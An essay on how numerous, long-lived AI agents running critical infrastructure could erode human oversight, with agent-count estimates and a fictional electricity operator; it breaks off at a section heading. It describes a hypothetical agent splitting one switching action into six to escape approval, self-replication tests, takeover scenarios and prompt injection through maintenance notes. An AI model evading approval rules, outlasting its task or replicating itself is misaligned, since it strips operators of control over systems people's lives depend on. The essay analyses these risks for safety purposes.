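# Numerous, lasting AI systems in critical infrastructure, and the pressure on human decision time

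## The scenario and the terms needed to follow it

Loss of control is one of the main concerns of AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for a situation in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. In one version, which involves no revolt, AI systems come to far outnumber people, keep running for months or years, and operate the electricity, water, payments and hospitals everyone depends on, in settings where the time people need to make decisions is a disadvantage. Ordinary commercial incentives, or the ordinary goals people give these systems, could then be enough to remove people from the decisions.

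Most of the systems in question are AI agents, which take a series of actions towards a goal, using software tools, without a person directing each step. After a power cut, for example, an agent might read the fault report, book a repair crew, order the part and then check whether the power is back on, whereas a chatbot that just answers a question about the power cut is not an agent. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, add that agents work with limited or intermittent human oversight. They see this as a difficulty for the law, since much regulation assumes that a person stands between an AI system's output and its effect on the world.

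### Four conditions

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would endanger lives or the economy. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) draws on a 2022 European directive that lists eleven sectors, including energy, transport and drinking water, as well as banking, public administration, space and food production. An AI agent can operate much of this infrastructure through software, without a robot arm.

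Human decision time is the time a person or institution needs to notice an issue, understand it, deliberate and act. It is usually much longer than reaction time. An engineer may be able to press a stop button within a second of an alarm but need twenty minutes to work out whether stopping is the right decision. A regulator may need a year to answer the same question.

The scenario has four conditions: AI systems are numerous, they last a long time, they run critical infrastructure, and the time humans take to make decisions is treated as a drawback. Any one of these conditions can hold without the other three.

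Each feature of the scenario can occur without the others. A publisher could start fifty thousand agents on a Monday evening, each to check the footnotes of one old book, and all of them could be gone by midnight. An editor could then read their corrections whenever she liked. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a real case of persistence, in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine for about a month. The agent sold novelty metal cubes below cost and lost money, but nothing important depended on it. In infrastructure, a water company could let one AI system operate its pumps for a single night's test, with an engineer free to take an hour over every step. Human decision time can be a disadvantage even when a lone agent is bidding for a concert ticket, because the ticket may go to someone else while the user is still reading the confirmation message.

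None of these cases is alarming by itself, but in combination each condition can rule out the obvious remedy for another. A company with too many agents to check could slow them all down, unless delays are expensive. The owner of a long-running agent that misbehaves could switch it off, unless a hospital's electricity depends on it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how civilisation could fail, describes this last case, in which an organisation keeps the authority to shut a system down but has no acceptable way to continue essential services afterwards.

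*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) describes a scale that Stix and colleagues drew up in 2025. The scale grades a loss of control by how badly it affects people and how hard its consequences are to interrupt. A severe loss of control is "bounded" if someone can still stop it and "strict" if stopping it is very hard. Putting AI systems in charge of infrastructure raises the severity, while the other three conditions mostly affect how hard the consequences are to interrupt.

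Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave an extreme version of this in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021). Once people have delegated their work to 100 billion AI "employees", he argued, they have no other way of getting it done, and the AI systems are collectively powerful enough to stop anyone who tries to undo the change. The number is an illustration, not a forecast. His first reason assumes only that people depend on the AI systems, which is all the four conditions establish, while his second requires that the systems would resist.

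### A human in, on and out of the loop

Suppose that a regional electricity operator supplies two million people. Its network has several thousand remote-controlled switches. Opening or closing one of them sends current by another path, which can relieve an overloaded line or bring a dark street back. Forty AI agents watch the network, one to a district, and propose switching actions, about twenty an hour between them on a normal day. Three engineers sit in the control room. A careful check of one proposal takes five minutes, so the three of them could get through 36 an hour if they did nothing else. (The company is fictional and so are its numbers.)

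With a human in the loop, an agent's action waits for a person's approval. If the agent finds a power line running hot and proposes closing a switch, the switch stays open until an engineer agrees. With a human on the loop, the agent closes the switch itself while engineers watch, and they can reverse the action or halt the agent. With humans out of the loop, the agent closes the switch and the current shifts before anyone can step in.

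Sharma and Pursiainen assign these three arrangements to different jobs rather than ranking them from safe to dangerous. They would require approval for restoring service and reconfiguring the network, where a mistake may do great harm. They consider supervision enough for steady running and for predicting which parts need maintenance. People are physically too slow to help with balancing load within milliseconds or keeping one electrical failure from setting off the next, so they accept full automation there, provided the system has predefined safety limits and a fallback. One company might use all three at once. Sharma and Pursiainen also describe a fourth arrangement, "human in command", in which people set the goals, the limits and the thresholds for escalation. They reserve it for crises and other strategic decisions.

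These labels describe the intended arrangement, but timing can change which one applies in practice. Suppose an agent closes a switch and overloads a neighbouring line. Forty seconds later, the line's automatic protection disconnects it, leaving a hospital on its emergency generator. If the engineers need five minutes to understand what is happening, they are out of the loop, even though the manual places them on it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI and security in critical infrastructure, treats this as a gap between nominal and effective control, and lists AI systems that make decisions faster than humans can monitor and approve them among the causes. A person is therefore effectively on the loop only if the human decision time is shorter than the time until the effect becomes irreversible.

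### Three routes to the same place

Let the operator begin with a human in the loop for every switching action. It could lose that safeguard in three ways.

To save time, management may remove the step that requires an engineer. Suppose a neighbouring operator restores power after a typical fault in four minutes, while this one takes nine, five of them spent waiting for an engineer, and newspapers publish both figures. The company then lets agents carry out routine switching under supervision, and a year later it extends this to all switching. None of these decisions is foolish. Bengio and colleagues write that companies under such pressure may cut back on safeguards that cost money or take time. They call the broader result passive loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI so heavily for important functions that human control weakens.

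The agents may also act without waiting because of their objectives. Suppose management keeps the approval rule but scores the agents on the minutes that customers spend without power. Every minute a proposal sits in the queue makes the score worse, so an agent that can choose among several plans will tend to favour those that need no approval. If the rule exempts small switching actions, the agent may split one large action into six small ones. It need not be hostile to the engineers to do this, because their five minutes count as a delay just as a slow switch would. It is uncertain how often real systems would behave this way. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) found that agents continued rather than stopped in 13 of 22 reported incidents, but such a count is little evidence of why they continued or how common this is.

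The review can also become inadequate while the engineers stay at their desks and the rule stays in force. The company finds its agents useful and installs four hundred of them, which together propose two hundred actions an hour. If the three engineers keep spending five minutes on each proposal, the backlog grows by 164 an hour. If they clear the queue, each proposal gets only 54 seconds of one engineer's attention. Every action still has a person's approval on record. Even a handful of proposals would cause the same problem if each were too complicated for an engineer to follow. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* includes the case of a person who approves a decision without being able to evaluate it adequately.

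These problems should be kept distinct because they need different fixes. Hiring more engineers would help with a flood of proposals but would not change an objective that penalises waiting. A law requiring human approval would stop management from abolishing it, but might well lead to more 54-second approvals. One problem can also make another worse. Once the engineers approve everything, a manager can fairly argue that their approval adds only delay.

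### How this differs from a takeover

Accounts of an AI takeover usually describe an identifiable system acting at an identifiable time. The system has aims of its own, hides them, gathers the means to act, and then acts against the people who could stop it. Uuk and colleagues study the capacities that such a system would need. They group these under "active loss of control", meaning that AI systems behave in ways that circumvent or oppose human oversight. They graded 19 studies of eight properties, including strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication, and rated the evidence "weakly plausible". This rating describes the quality and direction of the evidence from systems available up to mid-2025, and is not a probability.

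They left passive loss of control out of the assessment, so their verdict does not apply to an operator that removes its own engineers, or to engineers who can no longer keep up. The agent that splits one switching action into six is an awkward case because it circumvents oversight, which they count as active loss of control, but makes no bid for power.

In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux warns that people might lose their agency without any clear, dramatic moment. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) describes this process mathematically. It would be hard to say on which day the electricity operator's engineers lost control, and therefore when anyone should have raised the alarm.

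### Where the idea comes from

Christiano had drawn much the same contrast two years before the interview. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) says that failure will probably not look like the stereotype of a malicious AI system that takes its creators by surprise. It describes an alternative in two parts. In the first, trial and error works well for goals that people can measure over a short time, and badly for other goals. For example, it is easier to reduce reported crimes than to prevent crime. Machine learning widens the gap because it can search an enormous number of strategies for the measurable goal. For a while, people notice the damage and correct the measures. Then the corrections become too complicated for human reasoning, and people hand them to the same kind of trial and error, which again pursues something measurable. Meanwhile, people really are getting richer, and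 there may never be a point when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

The second part of Christiano's scenario assumes more. Training keeps whatever performs well, and a system that seeks influence for its own sake would perform well because that is how it gains influence. Christiano says he does not know how often training would produce such systems. If it did, they would make themselves useful until some shock, perhaps a war or a cyberattack, set off a chain of automation failures from which people could not recover. He also sketches a version without any visible catastrophe, in which military leaders give an order and find that it is ignored. A commenter under the post objected that its wording leaves readers thinking there are no robot armies in these stories, when any serious army would by then consist of robots. That seems right, and it limits the contrast with a takeover,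 since the outcome may be the same even though the events leading to it are different.

The post argues through a story and offers no data. It also barely discusses time. The people in Christiano's story lose control mainly because they reason less well than the machines, which would be a problem even if the machines were slow. Later writing gives more attention to the idea that people might drop out because they take too long. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, imagined a web of automated companies, none individually to blame, for which waiting on human-run banks becomes "a waste of time". Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extended the worry to the economy, culture and the state. They argued that people could lose their influence over all three without AI systems coordinating to seize power,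 and that the systems' work would be too fast, too large and too complex to oversee.

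## How many AI agents could run at once, and how long they last

Nobody keeps a register of AI agents, so estimates of how many there could be start from the hardware. Agents run on chips in data centres, and each chip can serve only a limited number at once. Researchers know roughly how many chips there are but are much less sure how much computing it takes to do a person's work. Their estimates for a single company have ranged from the equivalent of about 100,000 human workers to about 80 million.

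### OpenAI's "digital workers"

The estimate with that range comes from *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, by Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) for the research organisation Epoch AI. They estimated how much human work OpenAI's computers could replace on tasks that AI could already do. They counted in tokens, which are fragments of text, usually a little shorter than a word, that a model reads or writes.

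Epoch AI estimated how many tokens OpenAI produces a day, first from its hardware and then from its usage. OpenAI seemed to have the equivalent of 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips for running models rather than training them. Such chips achieve perhaps 5% to 30% of their theoretical speed in practice, which leaves about 10^25 arithmetic operations a day. GPT-5 probably needs 100 to 600 billion operations per token, so the hardware could produce some 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. The usage estimate started from the messages ChatGPT was sending, around 4 billion a day. At 4,000 tokens each, that makes 16 trillion tokens, and business customers who connect their own software to the model might add a quarter, for a total of 20 trillion.

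A mixture of the two gave a median of about 19 trillion tokens a day. Epoch checked this against Google's figure of 35 trillion a day. Google's figure is for tokens processed, which may include text its models read as well as text they wrote, and this weakens the comparison.

The next step is to divide by one person's working day, and here the answers come apart.

| Method | One worker's day | Resulting workers |
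|---|---|---|
| Speed of human thought | 240,000 tokens | about 80 million |
| GPT-5's token use on METR's tasks | 800,000 to 8 million tokens | 2.4 to 24 million |
| Computation in a human brain | 10^15 operations a second | about 100,000 |

The figure of 240,000 tokens comes from a human thinking speed of 380 words a minute over an eight-hour day. Dividing by it assumes that a GPT-5 token accomplishes as much as a token of human thought. To avoid that assumption, Epoch used data from METR, which measures AI systems on tasks with known human completion times. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour, which scales to between 800,000 and 8 million for an eight-hour day. That is roughly 3 to 33 times the estimate based on thinking speed.

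The ratio depends on the task, so Epoch did not simply adopt the METR figure. GPT-5 can translate a text using far fewer tokens than a human translator's thoughts would take up, but debugging may be quite different. Combining the two token methods gave a median estimate of 7 million digital workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

The brain method, which Epoch mentions as an older approach, ignores tokens and divides OpenAI's computing power by the brain's. It gives a low number because it charges every worker for a whole brain, whether or not the task needs one. At GPT-5's cost per token, the operations a brain performs in eight hours would pay for about 50 to 290 million tokens, while GPT-5 got through a day of METR's tasks on 8 million at most. (Epoch calls the brain result about 500 times smaller than its own, but 7 million is only 70 times 100,000.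 Either way, nobody knows the brain's real figure with any precision.)

The estimate is of the volume of work on tasks that GPT-5 could do. It does not mean that OpenAI could have done 7 million people's jobs, because, as Epoch says, GPT-5 could not do most jobs from end to end at any price.

### Every AI chip shipped through 2027

A year later, Epoch estimated how many AI agents the world's chips could run at once. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) summarises a report by Jason Li, published on 2 October 2026. Li starts from the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor in an AI chip, because a shortage of it limits how many chips manufacturers can build. He uses projected memory shipments for 2025 to 2027 to estimate how many chips equivalent to Nvidia's GB300 could be built, then multiplies by the number of agents that one such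 chip can run at once. An agent here is one continuously running session of a model like those behind the coding tools Claude Code and OpenAI Codex.

Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, a list of its research in the field, gives a figure of 33 to 171 million agents that could run at once using the most capable models. The number depends heavily on the model. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives 30 to 60 million for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 1.9 billion for DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model that is much cheaper to run. These figures cannot be added together because they assume use of the same chips.

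Li and Bye also convert agents into employees. A week has 168 hours and a full-time job takes about 40 of them, so an agent that never stops supplies the hours of 4.2 people. The frontier range then equals about 140 to 700 million full-time employees, more than the roughly 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. The 1.9 billion cheaper agents equal about 8 billion employees. These figures count only hours, while the 2025 estimate was an attempt to measure how much work got done, so 7 million and 140 million are not points on the same curve.

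The number of agents a chip can run depends on what each agent is doing. AA-AgentPerf, a hardware test from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, measures how many agents a system can run at once while maintaining a set level of service. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the levels are 20, 60 and 180 tokens a second. According to NVIDIA, the test replays recorded coding sessions in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools, with an average request of about 27,000 tokens. Wccftech reports results of 57.5 concurrent agents for one GB300 and 1.4 for the older H200. At 57.5 agents per chip, 1.9 billion agents would need about 33 million chips.

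The newer chip is ahead by a factor of 41 in those results, but by a factor of 8 in Epoch's own index, according to the Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). The index assumes a different agent, which has 262,000 tokens of earlier text in memory and processes about 1,000 new ones per request. It is also an estimate of what the hardware could do. When Epoch checked it against a real system, Kimi K3 running on a GB300, throughput was about half the estimate.

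More agents can also run at once if each runs more slowly. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates how many tokens per second the world's existing chips could produce. The estimate is about 20 billion for Nvidia's Blackwell generation serving one large open model, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which collects Epoch's announcements. That is enough for a billion agents at 20 tokens per second each, or 111 million at 180 tokens per second. The number at the higher speed is probably smaller, since chips tend to work less efficiently when each user needs a fast reply.

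AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* instead trades number of copies for speed. It projects that at the end of 2027 a leading company will use 6% of its computing power to run about a million copies of a superintelligent system at 50 times human thinking speed. Together they would do roughly as much thinking as 50 million copies at human speed, but the situation would be different for the people nearby, because each fast copy would get through an eight-hour day's thinking in under ten minutes.

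Li's figures are therefore an upper limit set by hardware, reached only if the chips arrive, data centres are ready for them, and all of them run nothing but agents. In their revenue calculation, Li and Bye conservatively assume that only a fifth of the computing power serves paying customers. A fifth of the frontier range is about 7 to 34 million agents. Even that might exceed demand. At current prices it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year, whereas the leading companies' revenues will reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 if they keep growing fivefold annually.

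A commenter under the post objected that current prices are a poor guide because they keep halving. Stewart reports Epoch's finding that a fixed level of AI performance has become about 47% cheaper every quarter, or 13 times cheaper in a year. Finding work for cheap agents would be easier, so falling prices weaken the revenue estimate much more than the headcount. Still, as Li and Bye say, whether there will be enough demand is an open question.

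### When agents would outnumber people

On Epoch's numbers, AI agents will not outnumber the world's population of about 8.2 billion in 2027. Even if every chip shipped through 2027 ran the cheap model, people would outnumber agents by more than four to one. If the chips ran frontier models, the ratio would be between 48 and 250 to one.

The gap could close fairly soon afterwards. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, finds that total capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. If the number of agents grew at that rate from the end of 2027, with the population unchanged, the dates would look like this, taking "vastly outnumber" to mean ten agents for each person:

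| Agents at the end of 2027 | One agent per person | Ten agents per person |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 billion (cheap open model) | early 2029 | early 2031 |
| 171 million (frontier, high) | early 2031 | early 2033 |
| 33 million (frontier, low) | mid-2032 | mid-2034 |

These dates are conjecture because they rest on a trend that may not last. There is a case for assuming faster growth, since Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run agents grew much faster than raw computing power, which rose 2.6 times. But much of that growth came from a single change of chip generation. Epoch's index puts the gain per chip from the next change, from the GB300 to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform, at about 2.2 times, compared with 8 times for the previous one, and Epoch expects growth to slow. Shortages of electricity or money could slow it further, and better software could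 speed it up.

The global ratio is also an odd thing to worry about, because an engineer in a control room deals with the agents on her own network. Those agents may far outnumber her colleagues even while agents remain rare worldwide. The fictional electricity operator had forty agents and three engineers, or about thirteen to one. In a real case, METR found about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanging messages during the evaluation that led to the July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. That is a lot for one evaluation team to follow, though it is very few by global standards.

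### Why lifetime changes the number

Capacity sets the ceiling. Below it, the number of agents running at a given moment depends on how often people start them and how long they last:

concurrent agents = agents started per day × average lifetime in days

If agents start and finish at roughly the same rate, the average number running at once equals the number started per day multiplied by the average number of days each lasts. This is Little's law, which also applies to hospital beds and supermarket queues. Suppose people around the world start a million agents a day. If each lasts an hour, or 1/24 of a day, about 42,000 are running at any moment. If each lasts 30 days, 30 million are running, even though people start no more agents per day.

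The average can hide a few long-lived agents that make up most of those running at once. Suppose that, of the same million starts, 99% of the agents finish within an hour and the other 1% run for 30 days because nobody stops them. About 41,000 short-lived agents and 300,000 long-lived ones would then be running at once, so 1% of starts would account for nearly nine tenths of the running agents. A company that checked a random sample of the agents it started would correctly conclude that almost all of them stop promptly, but it would miss most of the agents running on its network.

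Hardware limits agents' lifetimes if they run continuously. Thirty million such agents would use nearly all the capacity at the low end of Li's frontier range. But a long-lived agent can be dormant most of the time. If it runs once an hour to read a sensor, it needs a chip for only a few seconds of that hour, and its notes can be kept in ordinary storage. Far more agents could therefore exist than could run at once. Dormant agents may matter as much to infrastructure as active ones, since they can hold the same permissions.

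### What keeps an agent running

An AI model does not by itself remember what it did earlier. The software around it keeps a record and feeds that record back to the model at every step, which is why much of the text an agent processes is old. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports that on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, over 85% of agents' tokens come from text the system has already stored. A call-centre consultancy found that 96% of the input to its own agents was old conversation. An agent's continuity therefore lies mostly in the file that holds this record. A new session that starts with the same file continues the work, and it can do so even if someone has replaced the model with a newer one.

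Suppose an electricity operator starts an agent during a January storm to keep track of repair crews in one district. The agent saves its notes, and an ordinary supervising program, of the kind that keeps websites running, restarts it whenever it crashes. The contractor who set it up gave it a password to the crew-scheduling system with no expiry date so that it wouldn't lose access during the storm. After the storm passes and the contractor's job ends, nobody is responsible for switching the agent off, and it is still moving crews around in June.

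This agent kept running because of decisions that each made sense in January. It wasn't clever and did nothing to protect itself. It could also have become harder to remove by June if the billing department had started to rely on its crew records.

If the password had expired after a week, the agent would have lost its authority even if the program had kept restarting. Killing the program without cancelling the password would have left the password usable by whatever ran next. Deleting the notes would have stopped a new session from resuming the work where it left off, but not from starting. In the formula, an expiry date limits lifetime, and it may reduce the number of agents much more than a limit on how many agents people can start.

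An agent could in principle also copy itself to machines its owner does not control. *RepliBench* (2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute, tested the abilities this would take: getting money and computing power, extracting the model's weights (the file of numbers that makes up the model), installing the copy on new hardware, and keeping it running there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models tested, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. The models could rent cloud machines and write programs that spread by themselves, but they struggled to pass the identity checks that some providers require and to set up a copy that would last.

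The Institute concluded that these models posed no credible threat of self-replication, though they were improving quickly. The tests took the steps one at a time, whereas an agent in the real world would need to complete all of them, and somebody might notice an unexplained bill. But the result may understate what current models can do, because the tested models date from early 2025 or before and much more capable ones have replaced them. The tests also instructed the models to replicate, so they don't show whether a model would try to do so without being told. The storm agent outlasted its purpose without any of these skills, and for now people forgetting to shut agents down seems a likelier source of long-lived agents than self-replication.

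### What a count of agents measures

Much of what is known about agents in use concerns tokens and money, which are hard to convert into a number of agents. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* measures the researchers' use by what it would cost at public prices. A doubling in that cost could mean twice as many agents, the same agents working twice as long, or a move to a more expensive model.

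Comparisons with people have the same problem. Tom's Hardware reports that, as of August 2026, agents on OpenRouter used 7.3 trillion tokens a day and people used 1.4 trillion, which Daniel Newman, chief executive of the Futurum Group, summed up as AI using AI five times more than humans do. Heffernan's *Industrialising Intelligence* cites a November figure of about seven times. Neither figure is a ratio of agents to people. OpenRouter classes each access key as "agentic", "human" or "mixed" using a score based on signals such as how often the key is used to call tools, and the agents' lead depends on what is in the mixed group. If 85% of the agents' tokens are reread text, only about 1.1 trillion a day are new, which is less than the human total (though some of that may be reread too). The figures also cover only one platform, and the venture-capital firms behind both sets have invested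 in it.

A ratio of agents to employees can mislead even when it is based on a real count of agents. If a firm of 1,000 people starts 100,000 agents a day and each lasts an hour, it could report 100 agents per employee by counting a day's starts, about four by counting those running at once on average, or 36,500 by counting a year's starts. If the firm also counts every automated account with a password, including old scripts with no AI in them, the ratio can be almost anything. Software vendors have a reason to prefer a large number, so a ratio is of little use without a definition of an agent and a time period.

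The number of agents is also a poor measure of their ability. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam argues that agents working in parallel get through many problems faster but add little on the hardest ones, where the gains shrink quickly and may stop altogether. He admits that the experimental data are thin. In a report listed by Epoch, Phil Trammell makes the related argument that even millions of automated researchers might be held back by the difficulty of dividing up a problem, coordinating the pieces and putting them back together. Both arguments are about discovery, so they are less reassuring about infrastructure, where much of the work divides up easily. For example, watching the switches in forty districts can be split into forty separate tasks, none of which requires a breakthrough.

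A large number of agents also doesn't guarantee many independent opinions. If the electricity operator's forty agents are copies of one model with the same instructions, they will tend to misread the same faulty sensor in the same way. An engineer who saw all forty agree might take it for strong confirmation when it was closer to one opinion repeated forty times. The agents can still diverge, because each has its own notes and district, and copies working towards different goals may even interfere with each other. The operator therefore has to plan for its engineers to read proposals from forty agents, even though perhaps only one separate judgement stands behind a decision.

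## What AI systems do in critical infrastructure, and with how much authority

A misreading shared by forty agents matters little if they can only write reports, and a great deal if they can open switches. What an AI system may do depends on the permissions and connections its owner has given it, which may have little to do with how capable it is. For an electricity operator with an overloaded power line, the options form a scale of five levels:

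1. The system informs. It reports that the line is running hot.
2. The system recommends. It proposes closing a particular switch, and an engineer decides whether to close it.
3. The system acts after approval. It prepares the command and sends it once an engineer agrees.
4. The system acts unless vetoed. It announces that it will close the switch in two minutes, and does so if nobody objects.
5. The system acts alone. It closes the switch and records that it has done so.

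The largest step is from the third level to the fourth. If the engineer is away, the switch stays open at the first three levels but closes at the fourth and fifth. At the third level the human is "in the loop", and at the fifth the human is "out of the loop". A human "on the loop" may be able to veto the action beforehand or only reverse it afterwards.

### How long each decision can take

In electricity, the time available for a decision ranges from a fraction of a second to several years. The figures below are typical engineering values and vary by grid.

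| Decision | Time available | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnecting a faulty transmission line | 50 to 100 milliseconds | Protective relay with preset limits |
| Correcting a fall in frequency | About 1 to 30 seconds | Automatic controls on generators and batteries |
| Adjusting power stations' output (dispatch) | About 5 minutes | Optimisation software, with operators watching |
| Approving planned maintenance | Days to months | Engineers and analysts |
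| Building lines and power stations | Years | Companies, regulators and governments |

A fast relay needs about one cycle of alternating current (16.7 milliseconds in the United States) to detect a short circuit, and the circuit breaker needs two or three more cycles to interrupt the current, so the line is disconnected in 50 to 70 milliseconds. A person takes around 200 milliseconds just to react to a light, so an engineer cannot approve the opening of a breaker during a short circuit. Engineers instead choose the relay's limits beforehand, sometimes over weeks, and study its record afterwards.

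People were never in the fastest control loops, and relays disconnected lines automatically long before anyone used AI on a grid. Sharma and Pursiainen accept full automation for balancing load within milliseconds, which people never did themselves. It is still unclear whether AI will move into the slower loops, where people make the decisions and have no physical need to rush them.

People are trying to speed up even the slowest of these. POWER's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* reports that Hendrik Hamann, chief AI scientist for innovation, science and security at Brookhaven National Laboratory, claims AI could do the studies needed to connect a data centre to the grid in minutes, rather than the months or years they take now. A company would still have to decide whether to build the connection, but it could no longer use the study as a reason to wait.

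The slow loops also determine how the fast ones behave. A relay that acts in 60 milliseconds in July follows limits that someone set in March. If engineers came to accept an AI system's recommendations for those limits, the system would influence the fastest decisions on the grid even though it had only the second level of authority.

### Fixed rules, narrow models and general agents

The same level of authority has different consequences depending on the kind of system that holds it. A relay follows a fixed rule, such as opening the breaker if the current stays above 2,000 amperes for a set time, so engineers can work out in advance what it will do. A narrow machine-learning model learns one task from data, such as predicting tomorrow's demand for electricity. Its prediction can be wrong in surprising ways, but the error is always in the same number, and the company learns the size of the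 error the next day.

A general-purpose agent built on a language model chooses its own steps and their order. Researchers at SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, point out that earlier autonomous systems were fairly predictable because they followed known rules, whereas these agents may respond differently to the same input. This makes test results a weaker guide to future behavior. If a relay passes a test a hundred times, engineers can be confident that it will pass again under the same conditions, but a hundred successful runs by an agent give them only a rough success rate.

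Unlike a relay, an agent that reads text can also take instructions from it. HSToday's *Agentic AI Expands Critical Infrastructure Attack Surface Beyond Governance*, an opinion piece by the former CIA official Jennifer Ewbank, describes how an attacker could use this against infrastructure. The attacker hides instructions in material the agent is processing, perhaps a maintenance note, and the agent carries them out.

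How much harm an agent can do depends heavily on its tools, though. If its only tool changes one temperature setting, and a separate controller without AI rejects any value outside safe limits, its worst action is about as limited as a narrow model's. Sharma and Pursiainen cite work by the standards body ISO on this kind of protection around AI-controlled equipment. If an agent has broad permissions, its owner may be unable to list everything that "acts alone" allows it to do.

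### A grid operator's AI reviewers

The best-documented use of such agents on an electricity grid is at the California Independent System Operator, which runs most of the state's grid and oversees reliability across much of the western United States. Power companies send it requests to take equipment out of service, mostly for maintenance. Analysts check each request, since losing two lines at once might overload a third. *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, by Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, described a pilot in which a language-model tool would find anomalies in these requests and give non-binding advice on next steps.

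Khuhro reports in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that the tool was in routine use by 2026. Khuhro is an executive at OATI, which supplies it, so this is partly an advertisement, though the grid operator presented the results itself at an engineering conference. More than 700 new requests arrive on a typical day and take analysts about 40 hours in total, or about three and a half minutes each. Every night the AI system analyses over 500 of them in less than eight minutes, roughly one a second, and flags anything odd before the analysts start work. Another agent monitors critical outages continuously and raises alerts.

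These agents inform and recommend, and the analysts make the final decision. If the system failed, analysts would presumably go back to checking every request by hand. While it is working, its flags could determine where they look. With three and a half minutes per request, an analyst will probably hurry through the unflagged ones, including any dangerous requests the system missed. When someone at the conference asked how to test for missed events, the panel answered in part that people provide a second line of defence. This is true only if analysts still examine the unflagged requests properly.

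Other uses in electricity have similarly modest authority. L.E.K. Consulting's *AI Breaks Out* found in a survey that 62% of utilities used AI to forecast demand and 53% used it to predict maintenance needs or monitor equipment. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* reports that grid operators have started using AI to isolate faults. That can mean opening switches, which puts this use higher on the scale of authority, but grids also have fixed-rule software for the job.

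Several more ambitious projects are still research or products on offer, and are not evidence that agents already operate a grid. Eurelectric's *Enline* (2026) describes an agent that runs grid studies and briefs control-room staff, but the description is a supplier's case for its own product. AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads* reports that Pacific Northwest National Laboratory is testing AI tools with Amazon in a laboratory control centre. The 278 research projects that the US Department of Energy announced in July 2026 include a "Scalable Agentic Grid Engine" for local distribution networks.

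### Other sectors

AI systems have more authority in some other sectors, often because each decision affects only a few people. Waymo's taxis carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, and the car's software makes the driving decisions. The software can send questions to remote staff, and the car should stop if it cannot continue safely. In December 2025, a power cut disabled traffic lights across part of San Francisco. By Waymo's account, so many cars sent staff requests for confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and the delays added to congestion. Waymo temporarily suspended the service.

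In finance, Mastercard's fraud models score a card payment in a fraction of a second and send the score to the customer's bank. The score only informs the decision, but the bank's software usually approves or declines the payment without human involvement. A customer whose card stops working can phone the bank. Ewbank writes that AI agents handle fraud detection, loan approvals and real-time trading, but narrow models do much of the fraud detection, and she names no bank that has given these jobs to a general agent.

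For health care she does name an operator, Amazon, which has made its Health AI agent available to more than 200 million Prime members. The agent interprets laboratory results, manages appointments and supports prescriptions, without involving a clinician in every routine interaction. These tasks fall at different levels of the scale. Explaining a result is informing, booking an appointment is acting, and "supporting" a prescription could mean anything from sending a reminder to renewing it. The fallback is a clinician at One Medical, a clinic chain that Amazon owns.

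In 2025, Deutsche Telekom and Google Cloud announced an AI agent to detect and correct problems in the mobile network. The announcement describes what the agent is designed to do, which is weaker evidence of its authority than a record of what engineers let it do. If the agent failed, engineers would have to find and fix faults with their existing tools.

Defenders against cyberattacks have a stronger reason to let software act alone. Ewbank cites a finding by the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton that attackers took under 30 minutes on average in 2025 to get into a network and begin spreading through it. Microsoft's Defender can isolate a computer or disable an account by itself when its models are confident of an attack, and the customer's security staff can reverse this afterwards. In a survey by the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported in Help Net Security's *Even with OT network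 visibility, critical infrastructure operators struggle with legacy equipment* (2026), 15% of infrastructure operators said they contained incidents within minutes through automation, up from 10% a year earlier. (Such automation need not involve AI.)

| Operator or supplier | Task | Authority | Fallback | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Independent System Operator | Checks requests to take equipment out of service | Recommends | Analysts check by hand | Routine, by the supplier's account |
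| Mastercard and banks | Block suspicious payments | Act alone | Customer contacts the bank | Routine |
| Deutsche Telekom | Corrects mobile-network problems | Unclear | Engineers make the repair | Company announcement |
| Waymo | Drives taxis | Acts alone | Car stops, remote staff advise | Routine in some cities |
| Amazon | Interprets results, books appointments | Varies by task | Clinician | Available to the public |
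| Microsoft and its customers | Contain cyberattacks | Act alone | Security staff reverse the action | Routine |

### Depending on AI without installing any

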